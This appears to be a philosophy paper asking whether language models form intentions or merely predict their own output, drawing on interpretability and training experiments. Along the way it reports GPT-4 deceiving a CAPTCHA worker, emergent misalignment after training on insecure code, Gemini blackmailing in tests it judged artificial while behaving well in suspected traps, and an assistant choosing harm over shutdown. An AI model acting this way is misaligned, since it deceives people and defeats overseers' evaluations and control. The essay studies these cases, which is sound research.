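Smaller models can show something that looks like a plan but works quite differently. Jacopin injected a rhyme word at the line break in models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. In 703 of 720 samples, the model began the next line with that word, and the rhyme at the end of the line did not change.

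A model without a usable plan at the line break can still write a line that leads up to its rhyme. Before every word, it can look back at the first line and work out the rhyme again, and it stays on course because the first line doesn't change. This is efficient enough for a network, but it is a strange way to intend something, because part of the point of an intention is to spare a person from deciding the same thing again.

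### A plan or a prediction

A strong cognitivist would say that "rabbit" could both direct the line and describe it, whereas Williams's contrast between intentions and beliefs seems to force a choice between the two. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common method for classifying internal states, in which researchers list the typical features of beliefs, desires and intentions, then check whether a state matches exactly one list. If an intention is a self-fulfilling belief, it should match both the belief list and the intention list, so this method would miss it.

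Williams himself gives the best reason for thinking that "rabbit" is a prediction. Many philosophers hold that a thing's function depends on its history. For example, hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive. During pretraining, a network only predicts couplets by other people and writes nothing itself. If it predicts that a poet's line will end in "rabbit", it is more likely to predict "like a starving" correctly. The "rabbit" state could have developed because it helped with this, in which case its ability to direct the model's own writing is a side effect.

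An ideal predictor shows how far this explanation can go. Suppose that after "His hunger was" its credence is 0.7 that the line will end in "rabbit" and 0.3 that it will end in "habit". Suppose also that the next word is "like" in half the lines that end in "rabbit" and in 5% of those that end in "habit". The probability it gives to "like" is then

P("like") = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.365

If the sampling program draws "like", the credence in "rabbit" rises to 0.35 / 0.365, or about 0.96. The ending is then almost settled, although the network has only updated its prediction on a word the program drew. If an experimenter had raised the credence in "rabbit" to 0.9 before the draw, the line would have ended in "rabbit" about 90% of the time. If the network had instead been predicting somebody else's couplet, the higher credence would just have been a mistake, because it would not have affected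 the ending.

So Anthropic's interventions show that the state affects the line, but not that the state is more than a prediction. The example also suggests an answer to Williams's worry about commitment. Something settles the ending before the model samples the last word, but much of this happens through the words already sampled.

There are also reasons to doubt that "rabbit" is a prediction about the model's own writing. Hanna and Ameisen found that their planning features aren't specific to planning and seem to represent only the planned word. A "rabbit" feature of this kind would also be active in an article about pets. To predict that the line will end in "rabbit", the network also has to represent the line and its ending, and to predict that it will end the line that way, it has to represent itself. The rest of its state at the line break may represent these things, but nobody has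 shown that it does. This lack of evidence also counts against calling "rabbit" an intention.

Training after pretraining complicates the question of what function a state has. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for text it wrote itself, so it could favour a state because of what the state makes the model write. Williams accepts that a state's function may differ between models, and points out that it may also change within one conversation. While a model is processing a long prompt, it isn't writing anything, so the state may only describe what is coming. The same state may direct what the model writes once it starts to reply.

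Marušić and Schwenkler's account of intention requires the belief to rest on what the agent sees in favor of the action. This is hard to test with poetry, because a good reason to write a word can also be good evidence that a competent poet will write it. For example, "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and goes well with a carrot. Someone choosing the word and someone guessing it would both think about these facts, so we can't tell which the model is doing from the considerations that activate "rabbit".

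An obstacle should show whether the "rabbit" state is a prediction or an intention. Ward (2026) argues that directive representations belong in an explanation when they help explain how a system reaches a particular outcome as conditions vary. An experimenter could let the "rabbit" state form and then force the line to begin "His hunger was a powerful". If the state is a prediction, the model should lower its estimate for "rabbit" and finish with "habit". If it is an intention, the model should tend to get back to "rabbit", perhaps by comparing the hunger to a powerful rabbit's, and this tendency should be stronger than in a model that had only read the same opening. Finishing with "habit" wouldn't rule out an intention, since a sensible poet might also give up on "rabbit" at that point.

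### Words put in a model's mouth

People can usually tell whether they meant to say something. If a ventriloquist made Hannah's mouth say "bread", she would know that it wasn't her doing. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can tell in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). The experiment had four steps:

1. Show the model a sentence and ask for the first word that comes to mind.
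2. Write the reply for it, using a random word such as "bread".
3. Ask whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident.
4. Repeat the conversation, but inject a pattern for "bread" into the model's internal activity before the point where the forced reply begins.

To get the pattern, Lindsey recorded the model's activity after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words.

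Without the injection, models typically replied that the word was an accident. With it, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Lindsey used 50 sentence-word pairs and counted how often each model disowned the reply. The injection reduced this most in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many other models showed a smaller drop. These comparisons use the layer and injection strength that worked best for each model, so they don't show how large the drop usually is.

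When Lindsey instead injected the pattern after the forced word, during the question, it didn't have a similar effect. So the model's answer depended on its state before the word appeared, not just on whether the "bread" pattern was active during the question.

The ability is unreliable. In a separate test, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that someone might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, it detected and correctly named the thought in about 20% of trials, and it never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. The 20% figure applies only to this test. The test worked best at a different layer of the network from the forced replies, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

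The model's answer about "bread" resembles practical knowledge in that it doesn't come only from reading the transcript, just as Hannah doesn't have to watch her feet to know that she is walking home. But on Anscombe's account, practical knowledge causes the action that is known, and here the experimenter produced the word, not the injected state. The model also answers after the event, apparently by comparing what happened with an earlier state. This is closer to Paul's account, on which we know what we are doing partly because we know what we decided. The model's answer is also fallible in a way that should worry a follower of Anscombe, because the model accepted as its own an action it hadn't performed.

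The experiment may measure expectation rather than intention. If so, a model would classify "bread" as intended only if it had given the word a high probability. Velleman might welcome this, since he thinks that intending is a kind of expecting. But people can expect to say a word without meaning to say it. An anxious speaker expects to stumble and will still say afterwards that she didn't mean to. A good follow-up would force an error that the model had strong reason to predict, such as a misspelling in the style of a character who always misspells the word. If the model classified that error as accidental too, its classification would depend on something besides what it expected.

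### "I will first check the file"

Models often write out what they are going to do. A coding assistant might begin with "I will first check the file" and then open it. Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when the plan appears in the model's output. Unlike "rabbit", this sentence is in the first person, names a particular act, and will be false if the model doesn't check the file. It also remains in the text and can influence everything the model writes next. If the model rules out editing the file until it has looked at it, the sentence plays part of the role of an intention.

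*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a case from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. The model had hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to write down its reasoning, GPT-4 produced "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and it then deceived the worker. The paper treats this as something like an intention to deceive, though one that depended entirely on the goal a human had given the model. An employee who follows instructions still forms her own intentions about how to carry them out, so this dependence is not a strong objection to attributing an intention to GPT-4. The word "should" is a bigger problem, because people often conclude that they should do something without having decided to do it.

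A written sentence isn't an intention, any more than a note on Bratman's handlebars would be. The note helps only if he reads it and acts on it. Similarly, "I will first check the file" can affect what the model does only through the state the network enters when it processes the sentence. That state could again be a prediction. In most of the text a network learns from, people who say they are about to check something then check it, so a network that simply continues the text will usually do the same.

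The plan may also come after the choice. Maar and colleagues cite studies in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. The answer seems to have shaped the reasoning. An experimenter could test whether a plan guides the model by changing it to "I will first run the tests". If the model runs the tests, the sentence is guiding it. If it checks the file anyway, the sentence only reported something decided elsewhere, much like the belief in Grice's theory. The experimenter could also ask the model whether it had meant to write the altered plan. A model that said no and still followed the plan would be treating the sentence as an instruction rather than as its own decision.

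Models also break their plans, for several possible reasons. A model that planned to check a file may skip the check because the user has since pasted the file's contents. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses changes like this to test for intention. If GPT-4 tells someone who is having a heart attack to call an ambulance, and intends them to call one, it should change its advice when it learns that an ambulance is already on the way. By this standard, skipping the check is evidence that the model was aiming to find out what was in the file.

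If a model says it will check a file and then edits it without looking, though nothing has changed, the statement may have been only a common way of starting a reply. One failure doesn't prove this, because a person can intend to stop at a bookshop and still ride past, as in Bratman's example. The model's response when someone points out the omission is better evidence. Anscombe's shopper, who comes home without the butter on his list, can't correct his mistake by crossing out "butter". If the model goes back and checks the file, it is treating its plan as the shopper should treat his list, but if it explains that it tends to skip this step and carries on, it is treating the plan as a forecast that turned out wrong.

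## Whether belief alone explains the behaviour better than belief plus desire

Suppose an experimenter shows that a model has a belief about what it will do and that this belief guides its reply. A Humean need not be troubled, because beliefs guide action on the Humean view too. They just can't do it without a desire. Cognitivists who want to count the model as a case of belief producing action by itself need a further argument. For a chatbot like Pangolin, it would go roughly like this:

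1. Training on descriptions changes what the model believes about its own conduct.
2. The model then behaves as described, although nobody gave it examples of the behaviour or rewarded it.
3. We can explain this without supposing that the model also has a desire which the behaviour serves.
4. So the belief itself moves the model to act.

### The premises

Premise 1 helps the cognitivist only if the training gives the model a belief about itself and does not also give it a desire. Training that meets one of these conditions tends not to meet the other. The Pangolin sentences mention only conduct, but the base models that learned them had hardly any self for the belief to be about. A recent Claude model more plausibly has beliefs about itself, but some of its training documents also ascribe preferences to it.

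Premise 2 is true of the particular behaviour, since nobody showed the GPT-3 models a German answer from Pangolin. But their pretraining text contained many people who behave as they are described, such as a character introduced as a German tourist who then speaks German. So the networks had already learned from examples a general tendency to match conduct to description. The behaviour was also weak until reward strengthened it.

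The argument is most likely to fail at premise 3. Suppose Hannah reads that her bus now leaves from the next street, and that evening she walks there. Nobody rewarded her for going there or showed her anyone else doing it, and only her beliefs have changed. But this doesn't show that her belief moved her without a desire, because she wanted to get home all along. The Pangolin experiments have the same structure. They show that the descriptions made a difference, but comparing the trained and untrained models would not reveal a desire that they shared.

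One difference between Hannah's case and Pangolin's helps the cognitivist. Hannah's belief is about how to get home, so the sort of desire it works with is obvious. The belief that Pangolin answers in German isn't about how to get anything, so a Humean has to find something the model wanted before the training and could get by answering in German.

### A standing desire in the background

One candidate is a desire to predict text well, since pretraining selects networks for doing that. But in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a network does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that pretraining rewards it for predicting them. Inferring that the network wants to predict tokens would be a similar mistake. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but many people don't want any. A model that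 wanted its predictions to come true should steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, such as one word repeated forever, and models don't generally seem to do this. Pretraining didn't reward it, because a network's predictions had no effect on the text it was predicting. "Tendency" therefore seems a better word than "desire" here.

A disposition to act as the Assistant would is a more promising candidate for the desire. If a model has this disposition and learns that the Assistant answers in German, answering in German becomes a way to act like the Assistant, and the belief works as Hannah's belief about the bus does. Post-training should strengthen the disposition, since developers reward replies that suit the character. The disposition would look more like a desire if it competed with other aims and led the model to find new ways of staying in character when the usual ones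 were unavailable.

If models have such a desire, this is a bigger problem for Setiya than for Velleman. On Setiya's view, beliefs about the Assistant should not need a separate state to turn them into conduct. Both versions of Velleman's theory already include such a state, and the sub-personal aim in the later version is close to what the Humean has just described. The main difference is that Velleman's agent wants to make sense to itself, whereas the model may only have a tendency to make a certain character consistent.

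Setiya can reasonably reply that not every disposition is a further mental state. When Hannah believes that it is Sunday and that the shop shuts on Sundays, and concludes that the shop is shut, she relies on a disposition to draw such conclusions. We don't say that she also needs a desire to draw them. Perhaps a tendency to act on beliefs about oneself is likewise just part of what makes those beliefs intentions.

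The reply would be less convincing if the tendency could come and go while the beliefs stayed the same. The smaller models that Berglund and colleagues tested may be an example, since they could state a chatbot's task but seldom carried it out. A Humean can say that those models had the belief without the desire. Setiya would have to say that they had the kind of belief that doesn't motivate, which is true on his theory but doesn't explain much. The evidence is thin, however, because some of the failures were due to lack of skill.

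### Belief-desire psychology in models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs and desires. One theory they consider is interpretationism, on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines each in terms of the other: to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true.

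If Stalnaker is right, the argument from Pangolin fails, because a model without desires would have no beliefs either. There would be nothing for its actions to satisfy. The cognitivist therefore needs a different theory of belief. The obvious choice is representationalism, which says that a belief is an internal state that represents the world and plays the right role in the system. Goldstein and Levinstein think this theory is easier for models to satisfy, partly because researchers can look inside them. But they point out that even representationalists usually give beliefs a role that involves desires.

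Their best evidence for a full belief-desire psychology comes from agents, which are models with access to tools such as a code editor. A coding agent breaks a large task into parts, writes code, runs tests, and tries something else if a test fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as believing that a function has a bug, wanting the tests to pass, and intending to rewrite the function. Models can also adapt to other players in games about dividing money. For example, GPT-4 asked for a smaller share when responding to offers if it had previously made offers itself.

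Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. Users set the agent's goals, and each session usually starts without memories of the last. Pretraining, later training and the prompt all influence what the agent does, so its apparent goals may be only a mix of tendencies. They think the most serious problem is that small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see a model as pursuing one goal by various means.

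Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two answers to this problem. Perhaps each conversation is a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. A Humean could treat pleasing the user as the missing desire, but that desire would explain almost any behaviour. It would fit a model that flatters the user and also one that criticises the user's work, since useful criticism can please too. They leave the question open, which seems right.

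The fact that users set the goals doesn't help decide between the Humean and the cognitivist. If a user tells an agent to make the tests pass, a Humean can say the agent complies because it wants to do what users ask. A cognitivist can say the agent concludes that it will make the tests pass, and that this conclusion keeps it working. Both accounts can explain why the agent tries again after a failure.

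The question would be easier to test in agents that store their memories, plans and goals as sentences in a file, which a language model reads when deciding what to do next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss such agents in *AI Wellbeing* and suggest that the best candidate for a desire in one of them is a stored sentence of the form "You desire that P". One agent, in a simulated town, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It went to every resident to invite them and ask what activities they would like.

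An experimenter could replace the sentence about what the agent desires with "You are going to hold a party" and leave the rest of the file unchanged. If the agent still went round the town just as persistently, a sentence in the form of a belief would have been enough to produce the behaviour. A Humean might answer that the language model had inferred the desire, since people who are going to hold a party normally want to. To test this, the experimenter could add to the file that the agent would much rather not hold one.

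### From a network with aims to a neutral simulator

If there is a standing desire, it could belong to the network or to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien monster with its own aims that plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation. It has no aims, and any aims belong to the simulated characters.

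An intermediate view is that the network contains a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. For example, developers might train a model to keep users engaged, and the network might learn to try characters until the user liked one. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted it. Similarly, a model could hide what it knows about the 2024 Olympics by switching to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020, which would mislead the user without any character lying.

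The shoggoth view fits the Humean theory, because the network would use a description of the Assistant to work out how to play the part, and would play it because of its own desires. The operating-system view attributes no desires to the network, but it doesn't help the cognitivist much, because the network's belief about the Assistant would be like Ruth's belief about Martin, which is nobody's intention. If there is a router, the mechanism that steers the behaviour may be too simple for either theory to describe.

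Marks and colleagues report an experiment that counts against the purest version of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. The task for heads was a probability problem about dice, one of the tasks Claude most prefers, and the task for tails was to write a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible, one of those it least prefers. The message stopped just before the result, so the network had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias towards the preferred task appeared across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, whereas the base model usually gave each side about 50%.

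Post-training seems to have biased the network towards what the Assistant prefers, even when someone else is speaking. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have acquired the preferences itself, learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or given other characters some of the Assistant's traits. On any of these explanations, a preference raises the probability of an outcome, and sampling then makes the outcome happen in the text. This resembles Velleman's early definition, on which a desire for something motivates the expectation that it will happen. It gives less support to the idea that belief alone explains the behaviour.

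### The same insecure code with a different prompt

Training by example provides another test, because researchers can keep the behaviour the same and change what it implies about the model. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for. The models also misbehaved in ways unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear in the original tests when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

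The self-belief reading explains well why training on insecure code affects a model differently when the user asked for that code. The persona selection model gives a similar explanation of why permission to cheat can prevent misalignment. Writing insecure code that nobody asked for suggests that the assistant is malicious or careless, while writing it on request suggests only that the assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

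In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this effect into a training method. They trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics problems, written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn to answer everything in Spanish and in capitals. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. Using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training on insecure code greatly reduced emergent misalignment. The prompt had to describe the trait. One that closely resembled an effective prompt but didn't mention errors in the code made no difference.

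In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model to answer in Spanish whenever the prompt was "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with the same prompt. The prompt limited how much the model learned to speak Spanish in general, about as well as an explicit statement about Spanish did. So what a model has learned about a character can affect what it learns from later examples. The method worked less well with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

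A Humean can explain most of this. If an assistant writes insecure code for someone who hasn't asked for it, a desire to do harm would explain its conduct, so the training strengthens that desire. If the user has asked for the code, the assistant's desire to help is enough to explain its conduct, so the training doesn't have to strengthen any other desire. The self-belief reading also depends on desires, since malice is a desire. On the persona selection model, the network comes to believe that the Assistant is malicious, and the Assistant then does what a malicious character would do. This explanation still combines a belief held by the network with a desire that belongs to the character.

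One of Tan and colleagues' results is harder to explain by a desire to do harm. They trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Liking bad music doesn't harm anyone, though a perverse character might like it. The prompt about being malicious reduced this misalignment as well, even though the training answers weren't malicious.

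Tan and colleagues don't mention beliefs or desires in their own explanation. If the prompt already makes the model likely to speak Spanish, Spanish answers are less surprising, and training has less to change in the model's general behaviour. The model may learn to speak Spanish only when something in the prompt triggers it.

Later work supports this suggestion. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answers as a Python string, as in the code examples, the rate was 25%. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes containing poison, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user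 was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined the models trained on conversations in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. GPT-4.1 became misaligned after this training, but the misalignment showed only when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts. After inoculation, a prompt similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring out the bad behaviour even if it meant the opposite. This is some evidence against the self-belief reading, because a model that acts on what it believes about itself should respond to the meaning of a statement about it, and these models seem to have responded partly to the form.

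Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment isn't a change of character. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the harmful training data, using the model's internal states from before it trained on that data. The closer a prompt was, the worse the trained model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would mean that misbehaviour always fell as distance grew. For models that they only instructed to be evil, the correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, with no consistent pattern.

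The relationship is probably weaker than −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the network layer that gave the best result. But they also found that rewriting the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, roughly halved the misalignment on average, although the content stayed the same. The internal pattern behind the misbehaviour also differed between models. When they removed the pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed from the medical model the corresponding pattern found in a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%.

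These results count equally against a single settled belief, such as "I am malicious", and a single settled desire to do harm, since either should affect the model's behaviour on most subjects. A cognitivist could replace the general belief with narrower ones, such as "I give bad advice when someone asks me for advice". But if each kind of prompt needs its own belief, the account explains little more than a list of the model's dispositions would.

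### Misbehaving in a test it recognises

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues more directly against desires, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's misbehaviour in tests that it recognised as artificial. The model behaved unethically in about 25% of such cases. It might conclude that the unethical option was expected if it took the scenario to be a puzzle or a simulation, but it avoided that option if it took the scenario to be a trap.

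The post argues that a model with a utility function would have a stable preference between, say, being deleted and blackmailing a developer. Its beliefs about the test might change how it pursued that preference, but not the preference itself. The post concludes that "it's just prediction all the way down" because Gemini's choices varied with its view of the scenario.

Several stable desires would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't follow. Someone who would never rob a bank may happily rob one in a video game, because she wants to avoid hurting real people and believes that nobody in the game is real. If Gemini had a similar desire, it too would misbehave in a simulation. A desire to do what the testers want would also fit the pattern. So would a desire to avoid getting caught, which would explain why Gemini behaves well in traps.

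The explanations predict different behaviour in new cases. The experimenter could present an obviously artificial scenario but mention that one of the emails in it will reach a real person. If Gemini wants to avoid real harm, it should stop sending threats. If it only continues the story in the most fitting way, this information should change its behaviour only if it makes the scenario look like a different kind of story. To test for a desire to please, the experimenter could tell Gemini that the scenario is a puzzle and that the testers hope it will refuse.

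*The Artificial Self* reports a better experiment, which the post also cites. An assistant with an assigned goal had to choose between taking a harmful action and being shut down. The researchers changed the description of the assistant's identity in some versions and its goal in others, and both changes had similarly large effects. This is good evidence that self-descriptions influence what a model does, and the post treats it as support for self-prediction. But a Humean would also expect changing the goal to matter, so the result fits belief plus desire at least as well.

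### When stated expectations and conduct diverge

If a belief about what one will do is enough to produce the action, people and models should usually do what they sincerely expect to do. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three open models from 2024, using a game in which a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent is tripled before it reaches the partner, who decides how much to return. The models first stated which kinds of people would send more, for example by age or level of education, and then played the game as 50 different characters.

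The table shows the rank correlation between each model's predictions and its characters' behaviour, where 1 means the order matched exactly and 0 means no relationship. In the middle two columns, the models ranked people by how trusting they would be. In the last column, they predicted the amounts in dollars. Each figure is the median across nine characteristics.

| Model | Trust, without the rules of the game | Trust, with the rules | Dollars sent |
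|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The figures are rough because some characteristics had very few values. Citizenship had only two, so its correlation could only be 1 or −1.

Mannekote and colleagues also put each model's expectations into the prompt before it played. The correlation between expectations and behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. When they slightly altered the expectations first, the correlations between the altered expectations and behaviour were 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08, all lower than with no expectations in the prompt. So at least in a prompt, a description doesn't reliably produce the behaviour it describes. However, these descriptions were about groups of people, and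 a character who knows that older people tend to send more money needn't conclude anything definite about how much to send.

Another part of the study is closer to intention. Each model played a single character and predicted how much it would send over up to six rounds against a partner who always returned the same amount if possible. For most combinations of model and partner, predictions were worse for later rounds. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models that reason at length before answering might be more consistent.

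Expectation and conduct can also differ within a single reply. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that this was correct. But it began its answer by calling the sum incorrect, then apologised and corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to such simple questions.

People also fail to do what they have said they will do, and weakness of will is a common explanation. Hannah may resolve to swim before work, think that swimming is best, and still stay in bed because it is warm. A Humean can easily explain this by saying that her desire for warmth was stronger that day. A cognitivist has to say either that her belief that she would swim was never very firm, as Schwenkler says of Anna Karenina, or that something stopped it from guiding her.

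The failures in the money game don't look like weakness of will. There is no sign that the models had settled on an amount, and nothing in the game seems to have tempted them away from one. Their errors also grew with distance, as errors in ordinary forecasts often do. Haiku's mistake is more like Bratman's riding past the bookshop on automatic pilot, where habit overrides a conclusion already reached. To find something like weakness of will, an experimenter would have to get a model to commit to a course of action and then make an alternative increasingly attractive.

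### Predictions that differ

The table compares three accounts of a model that behaves as described in its training. "Belief alone" is Setiya's view applied to models. "Belief plus desire" covers the Humean view and, for these purposes, Velleman's early theory. On the "dispositions only" account, the model has learned many separate links between kinds of prompt and kinds of reply, and any beliefs it has about its conduct don't affect that conduct.

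| Experiment | Belief alone | Belief plus desire | Dispositions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the belief that it will answer in German, just before it replies | German answers become rarer | German answers become rarer | German answers stay as common |
| Weaken any general tendency to act like the Assistant, but leave the belief | German answers continue | German answers become rarer, at least until the belief catches up | There is no general tendency to weaken |
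| Train one copy on "Claude tends to do this" and another on "Claude prefers to do this" | Both work equally well | The second works better, unless a desire to act like the Assistant lies behind both | The wording closer to the test prompts works better |
| Make an alternative steadily more attractive | The behaviour changes only after the model stops expecting it | The behaviour changes as the alternative improves, and the expectation follows | The behaviour changes only if the prompt starts to resemble different training examples |
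| Use a prompt that resembles the training prompts but has the opposite meaning | The behaviour becomes rarer | The behaviour becomes rarer | The behaviour still appears |
| Ask about subjects far from the training data | The behaviour appears wherever the belief applies | The behaviour appears wherever it would serve the desire | The behaviour fades with distance |

The emergent misalignment results on the last two rows favour dispositions. But those models learned mainly from examples of bad conduct, which may produce narrower habits than descriptions do. Weakening the general tendency would distinguish Setiya's account from the Humean one most clearly, but that experiment is probably also the hardest to carry out, because the tendency may be inseparable from the model's ability to write coherent replies.

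If belief alone clearly explained a model's behaviour better than belief plus desire, that would refute the claim that nothing can act without a desire, provided that the model's behaviour counts as action. A Humean could reasonably deny that it does for a chatbot that sometimes answers in German. The denial would be less reasonable for a model that chose means to an end and found ways round obstacles, because the Humean would have little reason for it except that the theory requires it. Nothing would follow about human beings. Hannah gets hungry and looks forward to dinner, and the case for thinking that desire moves her doesn't depend on what causes a model's behaviour.

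If belief plus desire explained the behaviour better, that would support the Humean view less than it might seem to. Models learn from human writing, so if humans act on desires, a model that imitates them will learn to write characters who do too. The model's desires would then be copied from ours, so they would not be independent evidence that every agent must have desires.
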